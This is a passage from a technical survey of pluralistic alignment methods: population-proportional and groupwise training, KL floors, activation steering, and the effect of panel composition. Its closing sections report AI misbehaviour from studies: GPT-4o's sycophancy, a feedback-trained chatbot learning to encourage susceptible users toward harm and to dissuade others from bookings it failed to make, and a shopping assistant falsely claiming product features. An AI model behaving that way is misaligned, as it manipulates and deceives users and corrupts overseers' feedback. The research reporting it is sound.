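To avoid giving everyone the majority's answer, population-proportional alignment, presented at ICLR 2026, aims to give each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Anonymous comparisons do not reveal these shares, but they put an upper bound on each one. If people follow their rankings, everyone whose favourite is A chooses A over every alternative, so the share of people who like A best cannot exceed A's lowest win rate. The method makes each response's probability proportional to this lowest win rate.

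In the three-group cycle, every response has a lowest win rate of one third, so the method gives each response a third of the time, as Nash training does. In the running example, if everyone always chose the response they liked better, the lowest win rates would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for both B and C. Dividing each by their total gives 67% A, 17% B and 17% C. The majority would get 0.78 and the minority 0.27, compared with 1 and 0 under Nash training. B is nobody's favourite but gets as much probability as C, because the win rates are consistent with a fifth of people liking it best.

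Noisy choices make the estimate even less accurate. With the running example's actual choice probabilities, the lowest win rates are 0.53 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.36 for C, and the policy becomes 39% A, 34% B and 27% C. This helps the minority, whose utility is 0.47, but average utility falls to 0.60, below the untrained model's 0.644. Even a response that everybody dislikes wins some comparisons by chance, so the method could waste much of its probability on poor responses if there are many of them. An adjustable parameter moves the policy gradually towards the response that beats every other, which reduces this waste but leaves the minority worse off.

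### Giving different groups different answers

As with group-robust DPO, a system that knows a user's group can tailor its answers. In the running example, each group would then get a utility of 1, while no single mixture can raise average utility above 0.80.

This is the idea behind Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which Brodkey and colleagues introduced in October 2026. If groups never overlapped, a developer could simply run Nash training for each one. But a user may be young, a parent and an expert all at once, and can receive only one mixture of responses. Treating every combination of traits as its own group would split the data into too many pieces. GLHF works as follows:

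1. Give every group its own mixture of responses, starting from the reference model, and a weight.
2. When a user arrives, average the mixtures of all the groups they belong to, using the weights.
3. Ask the user for one comparison, and use the answer to estimate how each response would do against that average.
4. In each of the user's groups, make the responses that did well more likely, and raise the group's weight if its mixture did better than the average.
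5. After the last comparison, use the average of the policies from all the rounds.

With enough data, GLHF achieves the Nash distortion bound for every group at once, with each group's distortion measured against the best fixed mixture for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The statistical error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents from the group, so a small group still needs enough members on the panel. Adding groups increases the error only slightly.

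#### The coffee ratings

The coffee experiment mentioned earlier used ratings from 3,369 people, some to simulate the training comparisons and the rest to measure utility. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 role-played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group, calculated from these ratings rather than for the theoretical worst case.

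| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF treating everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash training | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each response, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The gap between the first two rows shows that most of the improvement came from using group membership, not from the new algorithm. In the coffee study, both methods that gave everyone the same mixture raised average utility but left several groups worse off than with no training. The minority in the running example has the same problem. In the other study, training helped even the worst-served group, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and few raters liked them.

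People in these simulations always chose the option they had rated higher. This makes the theoretical bound infinite, so the measured losses were far smaller than the worst case. With noisier coffee choices, at a scale of 4, GLHF's figure was 1.09 and Nash training's was 1.27. At a scale of 0.5, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than no training.

The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment, using a reserved sample and some earlier knowledge of the data, so groups chosen without that knowledge might benefit less. Neither study trained a language model. GLHF uses the average of its policies, so it has to store the state from every round. This is easy for four coffees but would take a lot of storage for a large model. As with group-robust DPO, a user's groups must be known when GLHF answers.

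## Meeting stakeholders' requirements with the smallest change to the model

Worst-group training and Nash training both look for the best policy by some standard, and use the KL penalty only to limit how far that policy moves from the starting model. A developer can instead set a minimum that each group should get, then change the model as little as possible to meet those minimums.

### Penalties, limits and floors

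Maximising reward with a KL penalty leads to the same policies as maximising it within a KL limit. A minimal-change design instead sets a minimum expected reward for each group, called a *floor*, and finds the policy that meets every floor with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

With floors, the policy moves away from the reference model only until it meets the requirements. If the reference model already meets them, no training is needed. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used floors, but maximised average welfare above them and did not try to stay close to the reference model.

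### Solving for the smallest change

Write u_g for group g's expected utility under a candidate policy and f_g for its floor. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives each group a number λ_g, which can't be negative, and minimises

KL divergence − sum over groups of λ_g × (u_g − f_g)

The multiplier is a price, in nats per point of utility, for falling short of the floor. Once the multipliers are fixed, the floors add only a constant, and what remains is the KL-penalised objective with a coefficient of 1 and a weighted sum of the groups' utilities as the reward. The solution therefore has the exponential form derived earlier:

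π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(sum over groups of λ_g × g's utility for y) / Z

To find the multipliers, the developer substitutes this policy back into the objective, which leaves

(sum over groups of λ_g × f_g) − ln Z

and maximises the result. Its slope with respect to λ_g is f_g − u_g, so a group's multiplier rises while the group is below its floor and falls while the group is above it. The multiplier settles when the group is exactly at its floor, or reaches zero if the group is above its floor anyway. Only groups whose floors bind tilt the policy. At the solution, the same expression equals the KL divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the equivalent formula for a single reward.

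Suppose each group's floor in the running example is 0.5. The reference model gives the majority 0.71 and the minority 0.38, so only the minority is below its floor, and the majority's multiplier is zero. The minority reaches 0.5 when its multiplier is about 0.713, which makes the exponential factors 1 for A, 1.53 for B and 2.04 for C. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.500, 0.460 and 0.408. Dividing by their total, 1.368, gives the new policy's probabilities, about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.30. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.713 × 0.5 − ln 1.368 ≈ 0.04 nats. The majority gets 0.60, still above its floor, which confirms that its multiplier is zero.

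Huang and colleagues' constrained training method includes this problem as a special case. The method maximises a main reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while requiring safety scores to exceed the reference model's by chosen margins. If the main reward is set to zero, the method finds the smallest change to the model that meets those margins. A developer can score one sample of the reference model's responses and reuse it to try different margins before training. However, the requirements apply to average scores over all prompts, so the model could meet a group's margin and still serve that group badly on the questions it cares about most.

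### The gains that a small change leaves unclaimed

The table compares policies for the running example. The second row shows the policy the developer could have reached with the same 0.04 nats by maximising average utility instead.

| Policy | A | B | C | Majority | Minority | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Highest average utility within the limit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
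| Smallest change, floors of 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Smallest change, floors of 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Maximin, no penalty | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.94 |

Both groups would be better off under the maximin policy than under the smallest change with floors of 0.5. Even raising the floors to 0.6 gives the minority another 0.10 in utility and barely changes the majority's. The minimal-change design misses these gains because its objective doesn't reward utility above a floor. It meets the minority's floor with little change to the model, mostly by giving A less often and C more often, while the compromise, B, becomes only slightly more common. Average utility falls from the reference model's 0.644 to 0.58.

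The multipliers show where raising the floors further requires a larger change to the model. With floors of 0.5, raising the minority's floor by 0.01 would increase the change by about 0.007 nats. With floors of 0.6, both groups' floors bind, and raising both by 0.01 would increase it by about 0.1 nats.

When every group has the same floor, worst-group training with a KL penalty could also have found the same policies. Floors of 0.5 correspond to a penalty coefficient of about 1.4, and floors of 0.6 to a coefficient of about 0.1. In practice, the developer chooses floors instead of a coefficient, which lets stakeholders argue about whether 0.5 is enough for them. Few could have an opinion about a coefficient of 1.4. Floors can also differ between groups.

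Somebody still has to choose the floors, and it may be impossible to meet every group's floor at once. In the running example, no policy gives both groups more than 0.636, so with floors of 0.7 the multipliers would keep growing and never converge. Huang and colleagues assume that some policy exceeds every floor.

The meaning of an absolute floor also depends on the utility scale. If the developer's estimates of the minority's utilities had been half as large, only a policy that always answered C would give the minority 0.5, and the majority would get nothing. Huang and colleagues state requirements as margins over the reference model, which removes the arbitrary zero point, but the scale is still arbitrary.

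### Reasons to stay close

A small change limits how much anyone can lose, including people the developer never asked. For a stakeholder whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, expected utility can't fall by more than

√(KL divergence / 2)

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how much two distributions can differ. At 0.04 nats, the largest possible loss is about 0.15, however badly the panel represents the public. At the maximin policy's 0.94 nats, it is 0.68. The guarantee disappears at 2 nats. The RLHF runs of Ziegler and colleagues reached 6 and 10 nats, so the guarantee is useful only for changes much smaller than those.

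Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, add that keeping the model close to its starting point limits over-optimisation and helps protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. To see how unreliable rewards are, they trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a 20-point scale, the scores for a given response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variation was harmless, because some models scored everything higher, but the models also disagreed about the gap between good and bad responses, much more on chat than on reasoning.

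They then simulated a choice among three responses with noisy scores, starting from a policy that gave each response a third of the time. Ordinary optimisation left the policy worse than it started 39% of the time. When the method moved less towards responses with uncertain scores, this happened only 0.15% of the time.

That result also qualifies the case for small change. In their analysis of small updates, the chance of making the model worse depends on the update's direction, not its length, so halving an update halves the damage if the direction is wrong but doesn't make damage less likely. They prove that the safest direction depends on how uncertain each score is, which the KL divergence doesn't take into account.

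According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a KL penalty preserves some diversity in the answers if the starting model is already capable, but can hold back a weak model that has more to learn.

### How the reference model's bias survives

A method that stays close to the reference model also keeps that model's faults. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) explains this by treating KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the updated belief. If the prior gives a viewpoint almost no probability, weak evidence for it changes little.

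Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that RLHF can leave a large minority's preferences with almost no influence, even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer another. With no KL penalty, training produces the first response every time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the first response by 51/49, so a model that gave it 99% of the time would still give it about 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one side's preferences practically vanish, *preference collapse*.

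Their fix replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y), which rewards varied output. The best policy then gives each response with probability proportional to e^r(y), so the two responses in the example appear 51% and 49% of the time. On real text, the bonus also rewarded gibberish. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity rose from about 7 to 2,344, roughly as if the model were choosing among thousands of tokens at each step instead of seven.

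Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses that the reference model was reasonably likely to give and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This cut the divergence between the trained model's choices and the reward model's by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama-2-7B, compared with ordinary RLHF.

These figures concern pairs of exact texts, so they may be a poor measure of whose views a model expresses. Xiao and colleagues point out that a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one. A viewpoint can also be common even if every wording of it is rare. Matching the panel's choices also isn't always an improvement. In the running example, the pooled scores would give A 41%, B 36% and C 23%. The minority would get a utility of 0.45, but average utility would be 0.62, again below the reference model's.

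#### Collapse of viewpoints

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured viewpoints more directly. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end of each of six dimensions, and tested them on new questions, including some on topics, such as work and family, that never appeared in training.

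Supervised fine-tuning made the models choose the trained side on nearly every test question early in the first pass through the data. Further training made them less able to take the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to, a more important loss for a divided public. RLHF and DPO had the same effects, and the models lost more of this ability when the KL penalty was weaker. Staying close to the reference model therefore helps to preserve a user's option of asking for a different viewpoint, as well as preserving average quality.

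Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested viewpoint. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1 to recognise each side's answers, its ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained default. Similar wording in the instructions and the recognition questions may explain part of this recovery. The experiment shows what strong pressure can do, but because all the training was deliberately one-sided, it doesn't measure how much damage an ordinary mixed panel causes.

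They also propose a minimal-change method that starts from the RLHF solution rather than the reference model. The developer sets a target mix of viewpoints and finds the policy closest to the RLHF solution whose mix is within a chosen distance of the target. They prove that this changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Among responses that express the same viewpoint, the relative probabilities stay as RLHF left them. The new mix is a geometric compromise:

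new share is proportional to (RLHF share)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

Suppose a model trained with RLHF gives 95% secular and 5% religious replies to a question about grief, and the target is 70% and 30%. With α = 0.5, the result is about 87% and 13%. In two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the mix on another closer to its target. This version measures the mix across many prompts, so the model doesn't have to vary its stance each time someone repeats a question. The developer still has to choose the target mix, which is as political as setting floors.

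### Steering without changing the weights

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change a model's policy without changing its weights. The method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), adds numbers to the model's internal state while it is answering.

Before generating each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a score, or *logit*, for every possible token, and the logits determine each token's probability. MISVO adds a *steering vector* to the hidden state at each position, just before this last layer. If all the steering vectors are zero, the probabilities don't change.

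Like RLHF, MISVO maximises reward minus a penalty for movement, but the exact KL divergence is awkward to use because changing an early token also changes the context for every later one, which makes estimates of its slope noisy. MISVO approximates the penalty at each position by

½ × variance of the changes in the logits

where the variance gives each token its reference probability as a weight. This is a *Fisher penalty*, named after the Fisher information matrix that defines it. A vector that raises every logit equally costs nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A simpler penalty on the vector's length would charge for it anyway.

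The method repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a batch of responses with the current steering vectors, which start at zero.
2. Score the responses, and compare each score with the average of the others in the batch.
3. Adjust the vectors to make the tokens in above-average responses more likely, and subtract the slope of the Fisher penalty.
4. After the last round, return the highest-scoring response found in any round.

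The first batch comes from the unsteered model, so MISVO also uses it to estimate the penalty and then keeps that estimate. Entesari and colleagues prove that the penalty's slope is close to that of the true KL divergence when the vectors are small. The approximation can be far off when the vectors are large. If a token has a 1% probability and steering raises only its logit, by 5, its probability becomes 60%. The true divergence is then about 2.1 nats, but the Fisher penalty is only 0.12.

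#### Results on four models

The researchers tested MISVO on 500 prompts from a human preference dataset, using a small reward model to score the responses, and on 120 programming problems. They compared it with best-of-n sampling and with AISP, an earlier steering method. Each method could generate the same number of responses per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. The table shows the average score of the best response or, for the programming problems, the share of tests it passed.

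| Model | Preferences, best-of-n | Preferences, AISP | Preferences, MISVO | Code, best-of-n | Code, AISP | Code, MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 (1.2B) | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

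Entesari and colleagues count MISVO as best in six of the seven settings, but one of the six is a tie with best-of-n. The same reward model guided the search and scored the preference results, so some of the gain could come from over-optimisation.

"Minimally invasive" is also a relative term. On 100 prompts with LFM2.5, MISVO's final policy was about 47 nats from the reference model, measured on text the reference model wrote. AISP's policy was 304 nats away, and steering with no penalty reached 162. Best-of-n with 256 samples can move the output by at most ln 256 − 255/256, or about 4.5 nats. It scored 8.89 on these prompts and MISVO scored 9.60, so MISVO gained about 0.7 points but moved roughly ten times as far from the reference model.

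MISVO has no floors. A developer could add them by using the weighted sum of the groups' utilities as the reward, with multipliers found as above, but Entesari and colleagues did not test this. Generating hundreds of responses to every question would also be impractical for most assistants.

*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) uses a related technique, adding learned vectors to a model's internal activations, to match the opinions of particular groups. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, this brought the model's answers closer to a group's distribution of opinion than prompting did, even when the prompt included ten examples.

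### Choosing between prompting, steering and retraining

Prompting, the easiest way to change what a model says, doesn't always work. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calculates how far a model has to move before it reverses a recommendation. If it recommends an option 90% of the time, bringing it to an even split takes 0.51 nats. At 99% it takes 1.61 nats, and at 99.9% it takes 2.76. Balancing the interests of several stakeholders also requires a minimum change. If a model gives five stakeholders weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, making the weights equal takes at least 0.045 nats by Park's formula. If a company's requirements need a larger change than the vendor's training allows, the company has to accept the model's priorities, find another vendor or take the decision away from the model.

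To see whether prompts could move models this far, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination was within legal limits but rising. Each was a choice between an option that a vendor's training would probably favour and one that served the company. Park then added pressure to choose the second option, such as a warning of bankruptcy. The table covers only dilemmas in which the model had favoured the first option without pressure.

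| Model | Recommendations reversed under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before preference training and instruction tuning | 20 of 30 |
| The same model afterwards | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The untrained Llama model had favoured its original choices only 58% of the time on average, so slight pressure was enough to reverse them. The pressure consisted of short descriptions of the company's situation, not instructions to choose differently. The results therefore show that trained models resist hints, which a vendor may well want when safety is at stake. They do not show that the models would resist direct instructions. The experiments of Dierking and colleagues did use direct instructions, so they are better evidence that training can make a viewpoint inaccessible through prompting.

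Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, propose choosing the least resource-intensive intervention that works for each value separately. They start with a prompt, then try step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning, and finally a new round of pretraining if nothing else shifts the value. They measured how far each intervention moved ten values, such as achievement, tradition and security, in two small models, and used the results to assign an intervention to each of the 20 pairs of value and model. On a second dataset, the assigned intervention was the least resource-intensive one that worked for 14 of the 20 pairs (70%).

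Always assigning a prompt would have done better than the scheme, because a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases (85%) on the second dataset. The scheme was right in all 12 cases where it assigned a prompt, but in only one of the five where it assigned fine-tuning. In one of the other four, the value placed on power in Qwen2.5-7B, a prompt alone raised the score from 0.44 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to try a prompt first, but weak evidence that their measurements can predict when a prompt will fail.

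The easiest intervention may not be the one that changes the model's answers least. A prompt that nearly doubles a score takes almost no effort to write, but it may move the answers much further than light fine-tuning would. A developer who wants the smallest change therefore has to measure how far each method moves the answers.

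## When the feedback comes from few or unrepresentative people

Pooled, worst-group, Nash and minimal-change training all start from the comparisons the developer has. If a small panel made those comparisons, it can differ from the stakeholders by chance, even if the developer picked it at random. A panel of any size can also differ systematically, because some people were more likely than others to join it. Recruiting more people in the same way reduces the random differences but not the systematic ones, and collecting more answers from the same people fixes neither.

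### What 40 people can and can't tell a developer

Suppose that 5% of stakeholders belong to some group and the developer picks 40 people at random, about as many as InstructGPT had. Each pick misses the group with a probability of 0.95, so the chance that all 40 miss it is

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

There is another 27% chance that the panel contains exactly one member, whose individual preferences are then taken as the whole group's. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, the developer needs 59 people, or 299 if the group makes up 1% of the population.

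Asking the same 40 people more questions adds less information than the number of answers suggests. Someone who likes short responses will keep choosing them, so one person's answers resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if a person's answers are no more alike than those of different people and 1 if each person always answers the same way. For estimating an average, such as how often people prefer the shorter response, n people making m comparisons each are worth about

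n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

comparisons by separate people. If 40 people make 1,000 comparisons each and the correlation is only 0.05, the 40,000 comparisons are worth 40,000 / 50.95 ≈ 785. A developer who treated them as independent would expect a margin of error of about half a percentage point on an even split, when the true margin is about 3.5 points. However many questions the 40 people answer, the total never passes 40 / 0.05 = 800.

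Unlike chance error, bias does not shrink as the panel grows. If the minority in the running example is 20% of stakeholders but only 5% of the workers on the platform where the developer recruits, the share of comparisons that favour A over C will be about 71%, instead of the 64% that a representative panel would give. A panel of 40 recruited there might give a figure above or below 71% by chance. A panel of 40,000 would give almost exactly 71%, which is still about 7 percentage points too high.

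### How the choice of panel changes the preferred model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured both effects with real people. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participants included samples of about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

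The researchers repeatedly drew a panel from one of these national samples and selected the model that the panel rated highest on average. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others had 100 people who were all male, all white or all at least 45. The researchers then measured how well the selected model suited the whole sample, and how well it suited people who were not male, not white or under 45.

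Smaller panels more often picked a model that the population rated lower. Whatever average rating a developer aimed for, a larger panel appeared at least as likely to pick a model that reached it. Panels drawn from a single group tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well. In the American sample, for example, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than panels of 100 people drawn from the whole population.

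The all-white panels appeared to pick better models for the American population as a whole than representative panels of the same size did, but non-white people were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the all-white panel. A likely explanation for the higher average is that most of the population is white and a more uniform panel varies less by chance.

No panel could have chosen a single model that pleased most people. In the American sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others.

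The model rankings were also unstable. With 100 random people, the top ten models were hard to tell apart. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, although some of this could be noise. The topic mattered too. Zephyr-7B did well when people discussed controversial subjects but not when they could discuss anything, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. A panel can therefore be unrepresentative in what its members talk about as well as in who they are.

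These panels chose between finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how far training on their feedback would have moved a model towards each panel's preferences. Every model also had instructions to respond in 50 words or fewer. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that used PRISM's sample, reports that even this sample skews towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

### Opinions before and after training

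*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that training shifts a model's expressed opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with how 60 demographic groups had answered. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and falls the more probability has to be moved, and the further along the scale of answers, to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which was only pretrained, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained on human feedback.

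| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group in the table less closely, but the drop was smallest for liberals and high earners, so the ranking of the groups changed. The gaps between groups are small compared with the overall drop. Much of that drop occurred because text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, while people in every group disagree among themselves.

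Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose views OpenAI's feedback-trained model matched best resembled InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned against concluding that the contractors caused the shift toward those groups' views, because OpenAI had not published the data or the workforce behind its commercial models. Caution is also warranted because a feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the pretrained models. All nine models, including those with no feedback training, matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly, so pretraining probably contributed to those poor matches.

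Later work supports the finding that models lose variety. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three pretrained models with their post-trained versions on a survey about economics. When each model answered repeatedly as an individual respondent, the pretrained versions reproduced the spread of public opinion better. The post-trained versions were generally better at stating what the spread was, so post-training had not removed the models' information about other people's answers.

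The people who write demonstrations may affect a model's opinions more than the people who compare its responses, at least with ordinary comparison datasets. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models through each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations largely set the values they expressed. Preference training on widely used comparison datasets then changed those values very little, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed similar values. When the researchers built comparisons with a wider gap in values, preference training could override the values set by fine-tuning.

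In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They reworded each question 25 ways and trained three pretrained models on the groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance, so when a group supplied 70% of the answers, the models gave that group's answer more than 70% of the time. On other questions, the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers.

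The exaggeration remained when the researchers counted all of a model's probabilities instead of only its top answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though they still leaned towards the larger group. The researchers treated each group's most common answer as the opinion of the whole group, so the experiment can't show what happens to dissenters within a party. But it does establish that an unbalanced set of contributors can by itself skew a model, which Santurkar and colleagues could not establish.

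### Raters in the United States and Germany

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on different groups' ratings and varied how they recorded and combined the ratings. Each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. The prompts all concerned gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

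The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. The tables in the extended version of the paper (2025) show that these percentages are changes in odds, so the gaps in the share of participants who agree are smaller. If half the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of the men would. If half the white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 59% of the Black participants would. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference on any of the five qualities.

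The group differences are probably real. Seven of the 70 results were significant, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance would be expected to produce fewer than one such result. But a person's group does little to predict how they will rate a response. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within each group. A method that protects "women" or "conservatives" as a single group would therefore still average over much disagreement.

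The researchers next used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 compared with training on men's.

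The way the researchers handled the ratings had larger effects. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings kept, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings kept, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
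| One rating per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But part of the advantage of keeping every rating could come from having more data, since each response had about three ratings. The unanimous set was much smaller still, because raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Comparing averages with majority ratings is fairer because both leave one label per response. In that comparison, averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more. The two shorter scales were converted from the five-point ratings, so they don't show how people would have answered with fewer options.

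The AI judge is a bigger problem for the group comparisons. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard of toxicity and emotional awareness to every model, although the study was about groups having different standards. Black participants might have found the model trained on their own ratings perfectly emotionally aware, but they didn't evaluate it. Two human experts agreed with the judge 85% of the time on 50 responses, which is some evidence that its ratings are consistent with experts' but not that they reflect each group's views.

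### Feedback from users who choose to give it

Developers can also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products. This feedback is free and plentiful, but it comes only from users who click. Suppose that 10% of users love flattery and give one flattering reply in ten a thumbs-up, while the other 90% dislike it but give only one in a hundred a thumbs-down. Out of 100,000 flattering replies, the developer receives 1,000 thumbs-ups and 900 thumbs-downs. Most of the feedback is positive, although nine users in ten would prefer less flattery.

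In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, but not whether the users who clicked differed from those who didn't.

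The checks before release failed partly because they resembled the training signal. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

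#### Learning which users to exploit

A model trained on user feedback can also learn to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some gave positive feedback when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

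The conversations contained clues about each user's character, so the model could get the highest reward by giving each kind of user whatever that kind rewarded. If it had had to give everyone the same advice, feedback from the other 98% of users would have outweighed feedback from the susceptible ones. Group-robust DPO also relies on the model's ability to tell users apart when it gives a minority the answers that minority prefers. This helps the minority only if its feedback reflects its interests.

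Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem when 2% of users were susceptible, as the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings but backfired in one where a booking tool failed. There, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made the booking and instead learned to talk users out of wanting one.

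Williams and colleagues did not test real users, so their experiments don't show how common susceptible users are. The experiments do suggest that paid panels have one advantage, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. That protection is weaker when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

#### Feedback given too early

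The timing of feedback can also cause problems. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers who couldn't see the products' details. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on its price, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but the average value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did.

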